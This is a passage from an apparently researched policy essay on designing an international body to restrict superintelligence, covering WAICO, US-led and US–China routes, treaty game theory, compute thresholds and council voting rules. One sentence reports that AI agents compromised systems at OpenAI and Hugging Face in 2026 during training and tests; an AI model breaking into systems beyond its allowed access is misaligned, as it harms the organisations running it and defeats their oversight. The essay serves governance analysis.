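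WAICO's tasks fit that audience. Under the founding agreement, as Magliveras summarises it, the organisation is to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, help build capacity, encourage open-source development and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also meant to address AI risks collectively. Its remit is civilian only, and none of the listed functions involves inspecting a laboratory or stopping a training run.

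WAICO's language on sovereignty makes it harder to add such powers later. A statement from the conference chair, reproduced in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), lists respect for "the sovereignty of countries and the diversity of civilizations" among WAICO's guiding principles. A member facing an unwelcome inspection could cite that line. The same statement says AI must always remain under human control and asks leading companies to develop it prudently, but it provides no way to check whether they do.

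WAICO's two organs are a Council of all members, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council has a quorum of two-thirds of the members and decides by consensus. If consensus fails "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. These rules give China no veto. With 38 members, a quorum is 26, so 18 votes could carry a decision, fewer than half of the membership.

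The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that if membership stayed at three, two members would make a quorum, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first to ratify, so the treaty then needed two more ratifications.

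A member can leave WAICO by giving at least a year's written notice, and must still pay what it owes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, though WAICO's members have little reason to leave quickly because they have not promised to refrain from anything. The funding rules would be a bigger worry in an inspectorate. Members pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, but the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals if the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. A donation from an AI developer might be harmless in a training programme, but an inspectorate could hardly take money from the firms it inspects.

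As a starting point for a superintelligence treaty, WAICO has speed and a good deal of legitimacy in the Global South, but the United States is not a member and the organisation has no power over AI development. It could still influence a treaty. Magliveras asks how the UN could leave WAICO out of its deliberations if the organisation produced binding principles while UN bodies were still talking. Thirty-eight governments used to working through Shanghai would also expect a say in whatever came next.

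### An American-led coalition

OpenAI favours an international body led by the United States. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed one in May 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for one in July. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues had already written that work on superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems and require audits.

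"US-led" can describe two different kinds of body. The United States led the creation of the IAEA, which included the Soviet Union from the start, and of NATO, which existed to oppose the Soviet Union. A body like the IAEA could include China but would face all the difficulties of a US–China negotiation. A body like NATO could open sooner but would leave out the main rival. OpenAI is also one of the companies such a body would regulate, so other governments have a reason to discount its view of who should be in charge.

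Forethought's plan for a joint project is the fullest design for an American coalition. The main argument for a small founding group is that a few allies can settle terms faster than 193 states. The project would also be substantial from the start because the United States already has most of the computing power. Allies could add control of the supply chain, since the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and South Korea makes much of the memory. The founders could then offer conditional access to countries that joined later.

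This approach can leave the permanent rules unsettled for years, as it did with the original Intelsat. Its founders signed interim agreements in 1964, and permanent ones did not take effect until 1973. That was a sensible way to start for satellites, but a project that might build superintelligence within a few years could finish before its members renegotiated anything. The interim rules might then be the only ones that mattered.

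The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded a rival, Intersputnik, with eight allies. The world could live with two satellite networks, but two superintelligence projects, one in each camp, would be the race that a treaty is supposed to prevent. The nearest Chinese company is perhaps only six months behind, so Forethought's plan depends on China agreeing to stop or on the coalition being able to make it stop.

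### Washington and Beijing first

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nine-tenths of the large clusters with two signatures. It would not need a new forum, because the two governments have already set up a dialogue. It is also the only one of the four routes that fits what the American administration says it will accept.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put identical drafts before a committee of 18 states in Geneva. The drafts proposed a treaty of unlimited duration and had no article on disarmament, but the other members won changes on both points. The treaty that opened for signature in July 1968 had an initial term of 25 years and required all parties to pursue disarmament talks. Fewer countries would probably have signed if the two powers had refused to change their text, though India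 stayed out even with the changes.

Scher and colleagues think a third country's developers would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up, so the founders would have about that long to bring in everyone else who could build a frontier model. An agreement that reserved all decisions for the United States and China would make this harder, because those who joined later would have to accept rules they had no part in writing.

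A two-country agreement also depends on one relationship. A crisis over Taiwan or a new round of chip controls could end the agreement, and no other members would remain to keep the organisation going. The founders could reduce that danger by hiring permanent staff and admitting a few other states at the start, even if those states had little formal power.

### Why broad treaties tend to demand little

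In work beginning in the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett showed why recruiting as many states as possible to a treaty can fail when no authority can force them to join or stay. Barrett was studying environmental treaties, but the logic applies to any restraint that burdens the state that accepts it and benefits everyone.

Suppose there are 100 identical states. Holding back costs a state 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that holds back alone loses 2.5, so none does. If *k* states hold back together, the payoffs are

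member: *k* − 3.5  outsider: *k*

With three members, each would get −0.5, so they would not form a treaty. With four, each gets 0.5. If one of the four leaves, the other three no longer gain from the treaty and drop it. The state that left then gets 0, so it would have done better to stay.

With five members, each gets 1.5. But each member now knows that if it leaves, the other four will carry on, because they still gain from the treaty. By leaving, it gets 4 without contributing anything, so it leaves. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fifth member.

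The stable treaty therefore has four members, whether the world has 10 states or 200. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. In the world of 100 states, the treaty produces a total gain of 386, since the four members get 0.5 each and the 96 outsiders get 4 each. If all 100 held back, the total would be 9,650.

A treaty can attract more members by requiring less of them, which is roughly how WAICO reached 38 members within four months. Barrett's result also assumes that countries face no penalty for staying out. The Montreal Protocol imposed one by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. Such penalties, or rewards for joining, change a country's incentives to join.

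### When one builder is enough

In that example, each state that holds back does some good, whatever the others do. This may not be true of superintelligence, because if a single misaligned system could cause a global catastrophe, nine countries gain nothing by holding back when a tenth goes ahead.

If ten states can build superintelligence, holding back still lowers each one's payoff by 3.5, but each now gets 10 if all ten hold back and nothing if even one builds. A treaty with nine members leaves each of them at −3.5. With all ten inside, each gets 6.5, and a state that leaves loses that gain for itself and the others. The two stable outcomes are therefore that all ten states hold back or that none do.

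Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Barrett gives the example of smallpox eradication in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). As long as the virus circulated in one country, it could return to all the others. Countries had little to gain by leaving the work to their neighbours, and the campaign succeeded.

This is more encouraging than Barrett's four-member treaty in one respect, because a state that believes in the danger cannot gain by free-riding. But a government that regards superintelligence as safe and profitable sees the treaty as a loss of 3.5 with no benefit, and its refusal alone is enough to undo everyone else's restraint. A government that signs and then builds superintelligence in secret does the same damage.

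How well this describes AI depends on how dangerous each builder is. Suppose each state that builds superintelligence outside the treaty has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With ten such states, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 35%. If nine of them join the treaty, it rises to 90%, so partial membership helps a great deal. But if each builder's risk is 90%, the same treaty raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from almost zero to only 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is close to certain, so they need nearly every builder to join. People who think it is lower can reasonably settle for a coalition that reduces the number of builders.

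A partial treaty can also gain time if the states outside it are years behind. In either case, few countries could build superintelligence soon, so for now the founding group can be small, provided it includes them. WAICO's threshold of three ratifications from any countries would be a poor rule for a halt, because the treaty could bind its members while the leading developers carried on.

### Rival bodies and weaker rules

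The most likely failure is that several routes partly succeed at once. Separate memberships already exist. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024. DW's *US, UK, EU sign international AI treaty* (2024) reports that its sponsors called it the first legally binding international treaty on the use of AI systems. China is not a signatory. Two years later, China was in WAICO and the United States was not. In August 2026 Magliveras wrote that nobody had ratified the European convention, so neither camp has much of a regime to defend yet.

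Some countries have joined both sides. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, hosted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Belonging to both is harmless while neither body restricts anything. But if, say, an American-led body required its members to report where their AI chips were and WAICO adopted a standard that treated those reports as confidential, a government in both would have to break one of the rules or leave one of the bodies.

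Governments and companies could also seek out the weaker rules. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly because the taxes and rules there suit them. Similarly, an AI developer facing a limit on training in one bloc could rent a data centre in the other, or in a country that had joined neither. Host governments would face pressure to relax their rules to attract the investment.

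Since 1982, European port authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships that call at their ports, whatever flag the ships fly. This makes it harder for shipowners to avoid rules by registering in a lenient country. Governments could similarly attach conditions to something every AI developer needs, most obviously advanced chips, so that developers couldn't escape the conditions by moving a training run abroad. This would work only if the main chip suppliers applied the same conditions, and China is working to make its own chips.

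Early signs of this failure would be fairly easy to spot. One body would refuse to accept the other's safety tests, or a government would cite its membership of one as a reason to keep out the other's inspectors. A cluster of large new data centres in countries outside both would be a worse sign, because it would mean developers were already moving there.

WAICO's agreed functions include cooperating with other international organisations and promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI, and according to SESEC its Council may admit any non-member state as an observer. A US–China treaty could leave WAICO to run training and capacity-building while a separate agency handled limits on superintelligence. The two countries would have to write that division into the treaty early, before WAICO began setting technical standards that an inspectorate would also need.

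## Writing the mandate and keeping it current

The founders of a body regulating superintelligence would have to specify what it may and may not do. They can agree on much of this as general principles, but someone eventually has to supply definitions and numbers, and in AI the numbers may be out of date within months.

### Training, research, release or use

A treaty could set rules for AI research, training, release or use. Scher and colleagues would act early, by limiting training and leaving people free to run existing models. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control every computer that could run it, which is much more intrusive than watching large training runs.

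They would also restrict some research, though they concede that this is normally a bad idea. If a treaty limited only compute, developers would compete on algorithms instead. By one estimate they cite, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. Similarly, after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, navies raced to build cruisers right up to the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

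The drawback of a research clause is that an international body would decide what scientists may study. Under the ISIA draft, restricted research would include work on more efficient AI chips and any approach to AI beyond machine learning, and parties could not fund, teach or publish anything the agency banned. American courts might not allow that. If Anyone Builds It notes that in 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

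Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would instead regulate models at release. The organisation would license the interfaces through which outside software reaches powerful models, and a developer that broke the rules would lose its licence. This would burden laboratories much less, but it would not cover a model that a developer runs on its own premises without a public interface, a gap Bayer acknowledges. The AI agents that compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026 did so during training and tests, so a rule that applied at release would have come too late.

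Bayer's argument for a narrow mandate is stronger. She would confine the organisation to catastrophic risks and leave out privacy, bias and market regulation, because governments are far from agreeing on those. She also suggests that it could later add branches for ethics, human rights or data governance, which a government worried about sovereignty would probably read as a warning that the mandate could expand.

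### Military systems

The UN's scientific panel and WAICO exclude military AI. The ISIA and US–China drafts don't exempt armed forces from their training limits, so an army would have to obey the same limits as a company. Armed forces could still use the models they already had, including in weapons. Negotiators should say so early, because a defence ministry that expects to lose its drones will oppose the whole treaty.

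The IAEA's standard inspection agreement shows how an exemption can weaken a treaty. It lets states without nuclear weapons take nuclear material out of inspection for military uses other than bombs, such as submarine reactors. Inspectors then have to trust that the material stays in the submarine. An exemption for military data centres would be worse, since they could train the same models that the treaty forbids civilian ones to train. The ISIA draft instead lets the agency vary its inspections according to how sensitive each site is for national security.

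### Spreading benefits, and building

The IAEA promotes nuclear energy and also checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency with both tasks would have something to offer countries that have no frontier developers. But an agency that promotes a technology has a reason to regulate it leniently. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

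The parties to the Montreal Protocol handled funding separately from the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 they agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, according to UNEP's *Annex II* (1990). They also let those countries delay the cuts by ten years. A superintelligence treaty could include a similar fund, perhaps to pay for the regional computing pools that governments proposed at Bridgetown, but it could not allow a similar delay, because ten years of unrestricted training in even one capable country could defeat the treaty's purpose.

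Forethought's project would go further and build the technology itself. Its managers would run the world's leading AI developer while their governments banned everyone else's frontier training. They would have secrets to protect and equity to increase, so outsiders would want a separate body to inspect the project.

The two MIRI drafts would prohibit superintelligence but only restrict other AI development. Parties could continue smaller training runs, and the agency could exempt particular uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even from the ban on larger runs. The ISIA draft requires two-thirds of the executive council to approve an exemption, while the US–China draft lets the director-general grant one unless a council member vetoes it. Companies would lobby hard for exemptions, and a general-purpose model labeled as medical could wrongly receive one.

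### Why defining superintelligence is a political act

Legal definitions determine who has to stop a restricted activity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, a date that marked no technical change. China qualified because it had tested a bomb in 1964. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

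The superintelligence drafts would create a similar divide. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 in mid-2025 that were trained with more compute than the draft would allow. Companies that own those models would keep them, but newcomers could not legally train equivalent ones. Anyone can download some of the models, which reduces the inequality but does not remove it.

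The wording of the definition matters too. Scher and colleagues begin their paper by describing superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A developer could escape that definition by pointing to a task at which people still do better. Their treaty text instead uses the ISIA draft's test, the ability to destroy humanity. Governments would then argue about how dangerous a system is, which they already disagree about, rather than how capable it is. A government that trusted its own company's system would deny that the system could destroy humanity.

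Forethought's definition of AGI compares the cost of AI and human work. This comparison is easier to study than the end of humanity, but whether a system qualifies depends on wages and the price of computing, so the same system might qualify in Switzerland years before it did in Bangladesh.

Treaties sometimes define a weapon by its purpose. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. This approach works for lasers because nobody builds a blinding laser by accident, but it could miss a superintelligence that a developer produced unintentionally.

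Even "artificial intelligence" is hard to define. Scher and colleagues adapted their definition from an American whistleblower bill and admit it may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker. They kept it broad because a treaty limited to machine learning would reward anyone who found another route to superintelligence. Drafters could not borrow a definition from the Trump–Xi summits, because the White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

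### Why drafters use compute instead

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The Sanders–Casar bill's list of "precursor" traits has the same weakness if testers can find the traits only in a finished model. By contrast, a developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, and inspectors can compare the estimate with how many chips run and for how long.

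Arms control has used such proxies before. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, without having to agree on which warheads were dangerous.

Both MIRI drafts presume that an unauthorised run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the agency does not have to prove intent. However, a company with an oversized weather model would face the same accusation as a secret military project.

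### The thresholds in the US–China draft

The table shows how the draft's limits would work. The times assume efficient use of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. "Post-training" here means further training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect.

| Compute for one run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
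| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | A week to 2 years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | More than about 10 weeks |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, apart from agreed exemptions | More than 2 years |

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴, or five times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

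A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop the next generation of frontier models in both the United States and China. If negotiators raised it to 10²⁵, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would both become legal, and the ban would apply to the developers with the biggest budgets. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models above 10²⁵, beginning with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary*. American negotiators could reasonably suspect that a Chinese proposal for 10²⁵ was chosen to suit DeepSeek. If a lower limit let American companies keep their older, larger models, Chinese negotiators could similarly complain that it was chosen to suit those companies.

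Lowering the ban's threshold to 10²³ would give more protection against surprises, but people who build specialised models for science or medicine would then depend on exemptions, which a large company could obtain more easily than a hospital.

The monitoring threshold matters most to universities. A cluster of 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university lab has, so a lab would need permission to train a model on all its chips for more than a week. Under the US–China draft, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, even if the lab were in Toronto. The ISIA draft is less strict with small developers because a run may proceed if the agency does not answer within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline.

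Negotiators could exempt most university labs by raising the monitoring threshold to 10²³ FLOP, about ten weeks of computing on the same chips. But the agency would then see fewer medium-sized models, which it needs to test to learn how much a given amount of compute can achieve.

The limits also apply to single runs, and neither draft's training article states whether several runs on one model count together. A developer might therefore try to improve an old model through a series of post-training runs, each just under 10²³. Each run would still need approval, but a rule that added up all the compute used to train a model would be safer.

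### How a fixed threshold weakens

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what once took

10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP

To keep the most capable legal model at the same level, the agency would have to lower the threshold to 10²⁴ ÷ *g*ᵗ.

Scher and colleagues assumed that *g* was about 3, based on a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates are often higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho put it at around 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft, gives an overall expectation of about 20 for the following year, with an even wider range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*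 (2026) cites a lower range of 2 to 6.

| Yearly factor *g* | Time until a model like DeepSeek-R1 fits under 10²⁴ | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after 2 years | Threshold needed after 2 years to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 months | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 15 months | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 7 months | 10²⁶ | 10²² |
| 50 | 4 months | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁰ |

If Ho's best guess is right, the ban's threshold would have to fall within two years to the level where monitoring begins in the current draft. A year later it would have to be 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in under a day, so the agency would be policing ordinary computer labs.

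Some of this weakening has already happened. A developer in December 2026 could train a model as capable as DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with about 5 × 10²² FLOP if *g* is 10, or about 5 × 10²³ if *g* is 3. Either run would be legal under the draft with approval. The training run would still be roughly at the draft's limit only if *g* were at the bottom of Ho's range. Negotiators who copied the 2025 limit into a 2027 treaty would be agreeing to a much weaker rule than its drafters intended.

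These estimates are shaky, as Ho admits. Researchers often have to guess how much compute a company used, and companies can tune models to do well on the tests that define "the same ability". Another reason for doubt is that past gains may have depended on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared older and newer network designs and found that the newer ones had a modest advantage in small training runs and a much larger one in big runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the apparent progress would therefore have been much smaller if compute had stayed level.

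A treaty would hold compute constant, so the relevant efficiency gains are those that don't depend on scale. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), efficiency improved almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold independently of scale, or around 9% a year. At that rate, it would take about 15 years for a model like DeepSeek-R1 to fit under the treaty's compute threshold.

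Relying on the 15 years would be unwise. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) rests on small experiments and, as Ho points out, extrapolates their results across about five orders of magnitude. It also leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the recent progress. Under the treaty, developers would still have dozens of large older models that could produce training data for small new ones. In one early case Ho describes, researchers kept 97% of a model's performance in a copy that took 3% of the original's training compute.

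A cap would still slow progress even if *g* were high. The compute behind the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If better algorithms multiply that by ten, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. A cap removes the factor of five, and the research restrictions are meant to reduce the factor of ten. Credible estimates of how long the threshold would last range from months to 15 years, so negotiators cannot set it once and leave it unchanged.

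### How the Council of Europe kept its signatories

Negotiators can also make a mandate acceptable by exempting what governments most want to protect. For example, the Council of Europe's recent convention on AI requires parties to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), contains several large exceptions.

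The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt too, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy.

Private companies were harder to deal with. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration later. Each party must still address the risks in some way, but two parties could treat the same company quite differently and both comply.

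During the negotiations, civil-society groups and the EU's data protection supervisor complained that the text was becoming too weak. They had a point, since a government can sign the convention and change very little about how it treats companies. The usual reply is that the exceptions brought in countries that would have refused a stricter text. This is plausible for the United States, which had no general federal law on AI companies and pressed for flexibility in how to treat them, but it can't be tested because governments were never offered the stricter text to sign.

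Later events have also weakened the reply. The American administration that signed the convention has left office. The weaker wording attracted signatures, but nobody had ratified the convention as of August 2026, so it has created no binding obligations. That may change, since the European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU should join.

The compromise may still have been right for a human rights treaty. If one more government keeps its police from misusing AI, people in that country are better off, whatever other governments do. But if one builder of superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, people's safety in any country also depends on what other governments do. A secret project would most likely belong to a military or an intelligence service, and it would count as research until somebody released the result. The convention's exceptions would therefore cover almost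 everything a superintelligence treaty is supposed to stop.

The flexibility over companies is safer to copy. A superintelligence treaty could require that nobody trains above the limit and let each state choose whether to enforce this through licences, criminal law or public ownership. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way, since each party passes its own laws to bind its chemical companies.

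### Changing the rules without a new treaty

If governments had to ratify every change, the thresholds would soon be out of date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty have never been formally amended. Their parties have managed without amendments because a nuclear bomb today is recognisably the same kind of weapon as it was in 1968.

When waiting would pose a security risk, the ISIA draft lets the director-general immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that parties must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. Council members first seek consensus, but if they don't reach it within 24 hours, a majority of those voting can decide. The US–China draft includes the same 30-day power, except that either government can veto an extension.

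If *g* is 10, a threshold weakens by about a fifth in thirty days, so the director-general could respond before much was lost. The phrase "security risk" suggests that the power is meant only for tightening the rules, but the clause does not limit it to that. It also does not stop a director-general from issuing the same change again on day 31. A negotiator should ask for both limits, and for a rule on what happens to a training run that was legal when it began.

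The Montreal Protocol has a slower method that rests on much more consent. Talbot recounts in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that soon after governments signed the treaty, new data strengthened the evidence that the chemicals it controls were destroying ozone. The drafters had expected the science to change and had provided for regular assessments. Based on an assessment, the parties can make an "adjustment", such as a deeper or earlier cut in a chemical the treaty already controls. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification.

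UNEP's *Article 2* sets out the procedure. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they cannot, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal. That two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

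Suppose 150 developing countries and 45 others vote. A two-thirds majority is 130 votes, which the developing countries could reach on their own, but they would also need 23 of the other 45 to agree. If all 45 others are in favour, they still need 85 developing countries. Neither group can therefore impose a change on the other. In practice the parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, and the voting rule has mainly given both groups a reason to negotiate.

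This double majority dates from 1990. Under the original rule, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users great influence. An AI version of that rule would count computing power, and the United States, with 75% of the computing power in the largest clusters, could block any change alone. A double majority of states with frontier developers and states without them would be fairer to the rest of the world. But if the United States and China were the only states in the first group, a majority there would require both, so each would still have a veto.

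Adjustments are also slow. They normally take at least a year, with six months' notice before a meeting and six months' delay after it. By Ho's best guess, an AI threshold would lose nine-tenths of its strength in that time. An AI treaty could use shorter periods or include a timetable. In 1990, the ozone parties set timetables for several chemicals, with cuts due in 1993 and 1997 and a complete phase-out in 2000. An AI threshold could similarly fall by two-thirds each year unless the council voted to keep it, so that a deadlock would make the treaty stricter instead of weaker.

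### Expanding mandates and obsolete rules

Governments have reason to fear that a body able to rewrite its own rules will keep finding new things to regulate. The parties to the ozone treaty limited this danger by requiring an amendment to add a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. They can tighten the limit on a listed chemical by adjustment, without amending the treaty. At a meeting in June 1990, they adjusted the limits on the original chemicals and added others, including carbon tetrachloride, by amendment.

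The ISIA draft would let the director-general make both kinds of change overnight. Lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ resembles an adjustment, but moving the boundary of restricted research can bring a new field under control, which is more like adding a chemical. It would be easier to defend a text that allowed emergency changes to numbers but required states to consent to new fields of research.

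For larger changes, the ISIA draft lets any party block an amendment by voting against it or, where the council has recommended it, by rejecting it within 90 days, so one small state could stop an urgent amendment. The US–China draft, by contrast, would at first let the two founding governments amend the treaty by agreement between themselves. Other parties could suggest changes but not block any, so their parliaments would be ratifying a text that two foreign governments could later rewrite.

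Obsolete rules are probably the greater danger to a halt, because governments are less likely to notice them than an agency claiming new powers. Governments can respond to a claim of new powers by protesting, withholding money or leaving. A threshold that no longer restrains anyone prompts no such reaction, because every party can still report full compliance. To detect the problem, the agency would have to test models trained just under the limit and compare them with older models above it. The ban would be failing, even with full compliance, if the legal models were catching up and the council still could not agree on a lower limit.

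## Dividing seats and votes

Whether a council lowers an outdated threshold depends on who sits on it and how many members must agree. The ISIA draft would give 15 governments one vote each, the US–China council draft would let either government block a decision, and Forethought's plan would give the United States 52% of the votes.

### How existing bodies decide

Under consensus, a proposal passes if nobody at the meeting formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) works this way. Its founding agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, but members hardly ever hold one, and *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) describes a dispute over whether they still can. Australia argues that voting remains lawful. African, Caribbean and Pacific members reply that 75 years of practice have settled the matter. The consensus rule itself can be amended only if every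 member agrees, including those that value their power to block proposals.

This power can block agreements that many members want. Sixty-six WTO members negotiated an agreement on electronic commerce, and the organisation considered adding it to its rules in February and December 2025. Members failed to reach consensus both times, so the 66 have gone ahead through interim arrangements.

The silence procedure is a milder form of consensus, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. Naidu warns that a delegation too understaffed to follow the proceedings can be counted as consenting. The ISIA draft gives members 90 days to object to amendments that its council recommends. A small foreign ministry with no chip engineers could easily miss what it was agreeing to.

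If each state has one vote and decisions are made by majority, no single state can block them. The ISIA draft gives each party an equal vote in the conference of the parties and sets the quorum at a majority of parties. With 190 parties, 96 could hold a meeting and 49 could pass a decision, assuming that a simple majority of those present is enough. Budget contributions would follow a scale based on the UN's, under which the United States and China currently pay about 42% together, but the two countries would have two of the 190 votes.

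The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors combines equal votes with reserved seats. The outgoing board designates the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no country among the ten, the board adds the most advanced country from that region. In practice this fills 13 seats, and the general conference elects the other 22. Most decisions need a majority of those voting, and no country has a veto. In June 2025 Russia and China voted against a resolution that found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations, but the board passed it with 19 votes.

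Governments apply the seemingly technical test of "most advanced" politically. In 1977 the board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a more advanced nuclear industry but was under apartheid. Dividing seats by region also causes disputes over "arealess" states, which belong to no region and so have no practical route to a seat. *A Negotiating History of the Composition of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, covers the politics of these states. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge the board to 43, but by 2025 too few had ratified it.

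A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no vote against it from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. These five permanent members can abstain without blocking a resolution, and their veto does not cover procedural matters such as the agenda. The council has changed size only once, in 1965, from six elected members to ten.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) instead weights votes, mostly by how much money each member contributes. The United States had 16.52% of the votes in 2019, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019). Changing members' contributions requires 85% of the votes, so the United States can block a change alone. The IMF also requires 85% to expel a member and 70% to suspend a member's voting rights.

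The IMF uses a double majority to amend its founding articles, as the Montreal Protocol does for adjustments. Three-fifths of the members must accept an amendment, and together they must hold 85% of the votes. The two thresholds protect small and large members respectively. For a 2010 reform of the fund's governance, three-fifths meant 113 of 188 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). The US Congress held up the reform for five years. By January 2016, 149 members with 94% of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017).

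Computing power would be a bad basis for weighted votes in an AI body, because the United States has enough of it to win every ordinary vote alone. An 85% threshold would hardly be better. All countries except China together hold almost exactly 85% of computing power, so China could gain or lose its veto whenever a large data centre opened.

### What a vote is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three states have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The largest state can pass a decision with either of the others, so the state with 49 votes is no more useful as a partner than the state with one.

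The Banzhaf index measures this. It starts from every combination of members that could pass a decision. A member is decisive in a combination if the decision would fail without its vote. The index is then

member's index = cases in which it is decisive ÷ all members' decisive cases added together

In the example, three combinations can pass a decision: the largest state with the second, the largest with the smallest, and all three together. The largest state is decisive in all three, and each of the others is decisive in one. That makes five decisive cases, so the largest state has 60% of the power and the other two have 20% each.

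Similar oddities occur at the IMF. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) describes a proposed change there under which 38 countries would have lost voting weight but gained power by the Banzhaf measure. It also cites economist Dennis Leech's finding that the United States has much more power than its share of the votes suggests, but that its Banzhaf index drops steeply as the required majority rises. A very high threshold lets many members or small groups block a decision, so being the largest matters less. If decisions needed 100% of the votes, every member would have the same index.

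The index therefore compares members with each other but does not measure how easily the body can act. One measure of that is the proportion of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a decision. In a council with an odd number of members that decides by simple majority, the proportion is half. Leech thought the IMF's 85% rule severely limited its ability to make decisions.

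Both measures treat every combination as equally likely. Governments actually vote in blocs, trade favours and threaten to withhold money, so the numbers describe the voting rules but cannot predict how a particular vote will go.

### Fifteen equal votes

Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* would give the Security Council's five permanent members permanent seats on the executive council. The conference would elect ten other members for two-year terms, half of them each year. Most decisions, including whether to approve a challenge inspection, would need a majority, but appointing or recalling the director-general would need two-thirds.

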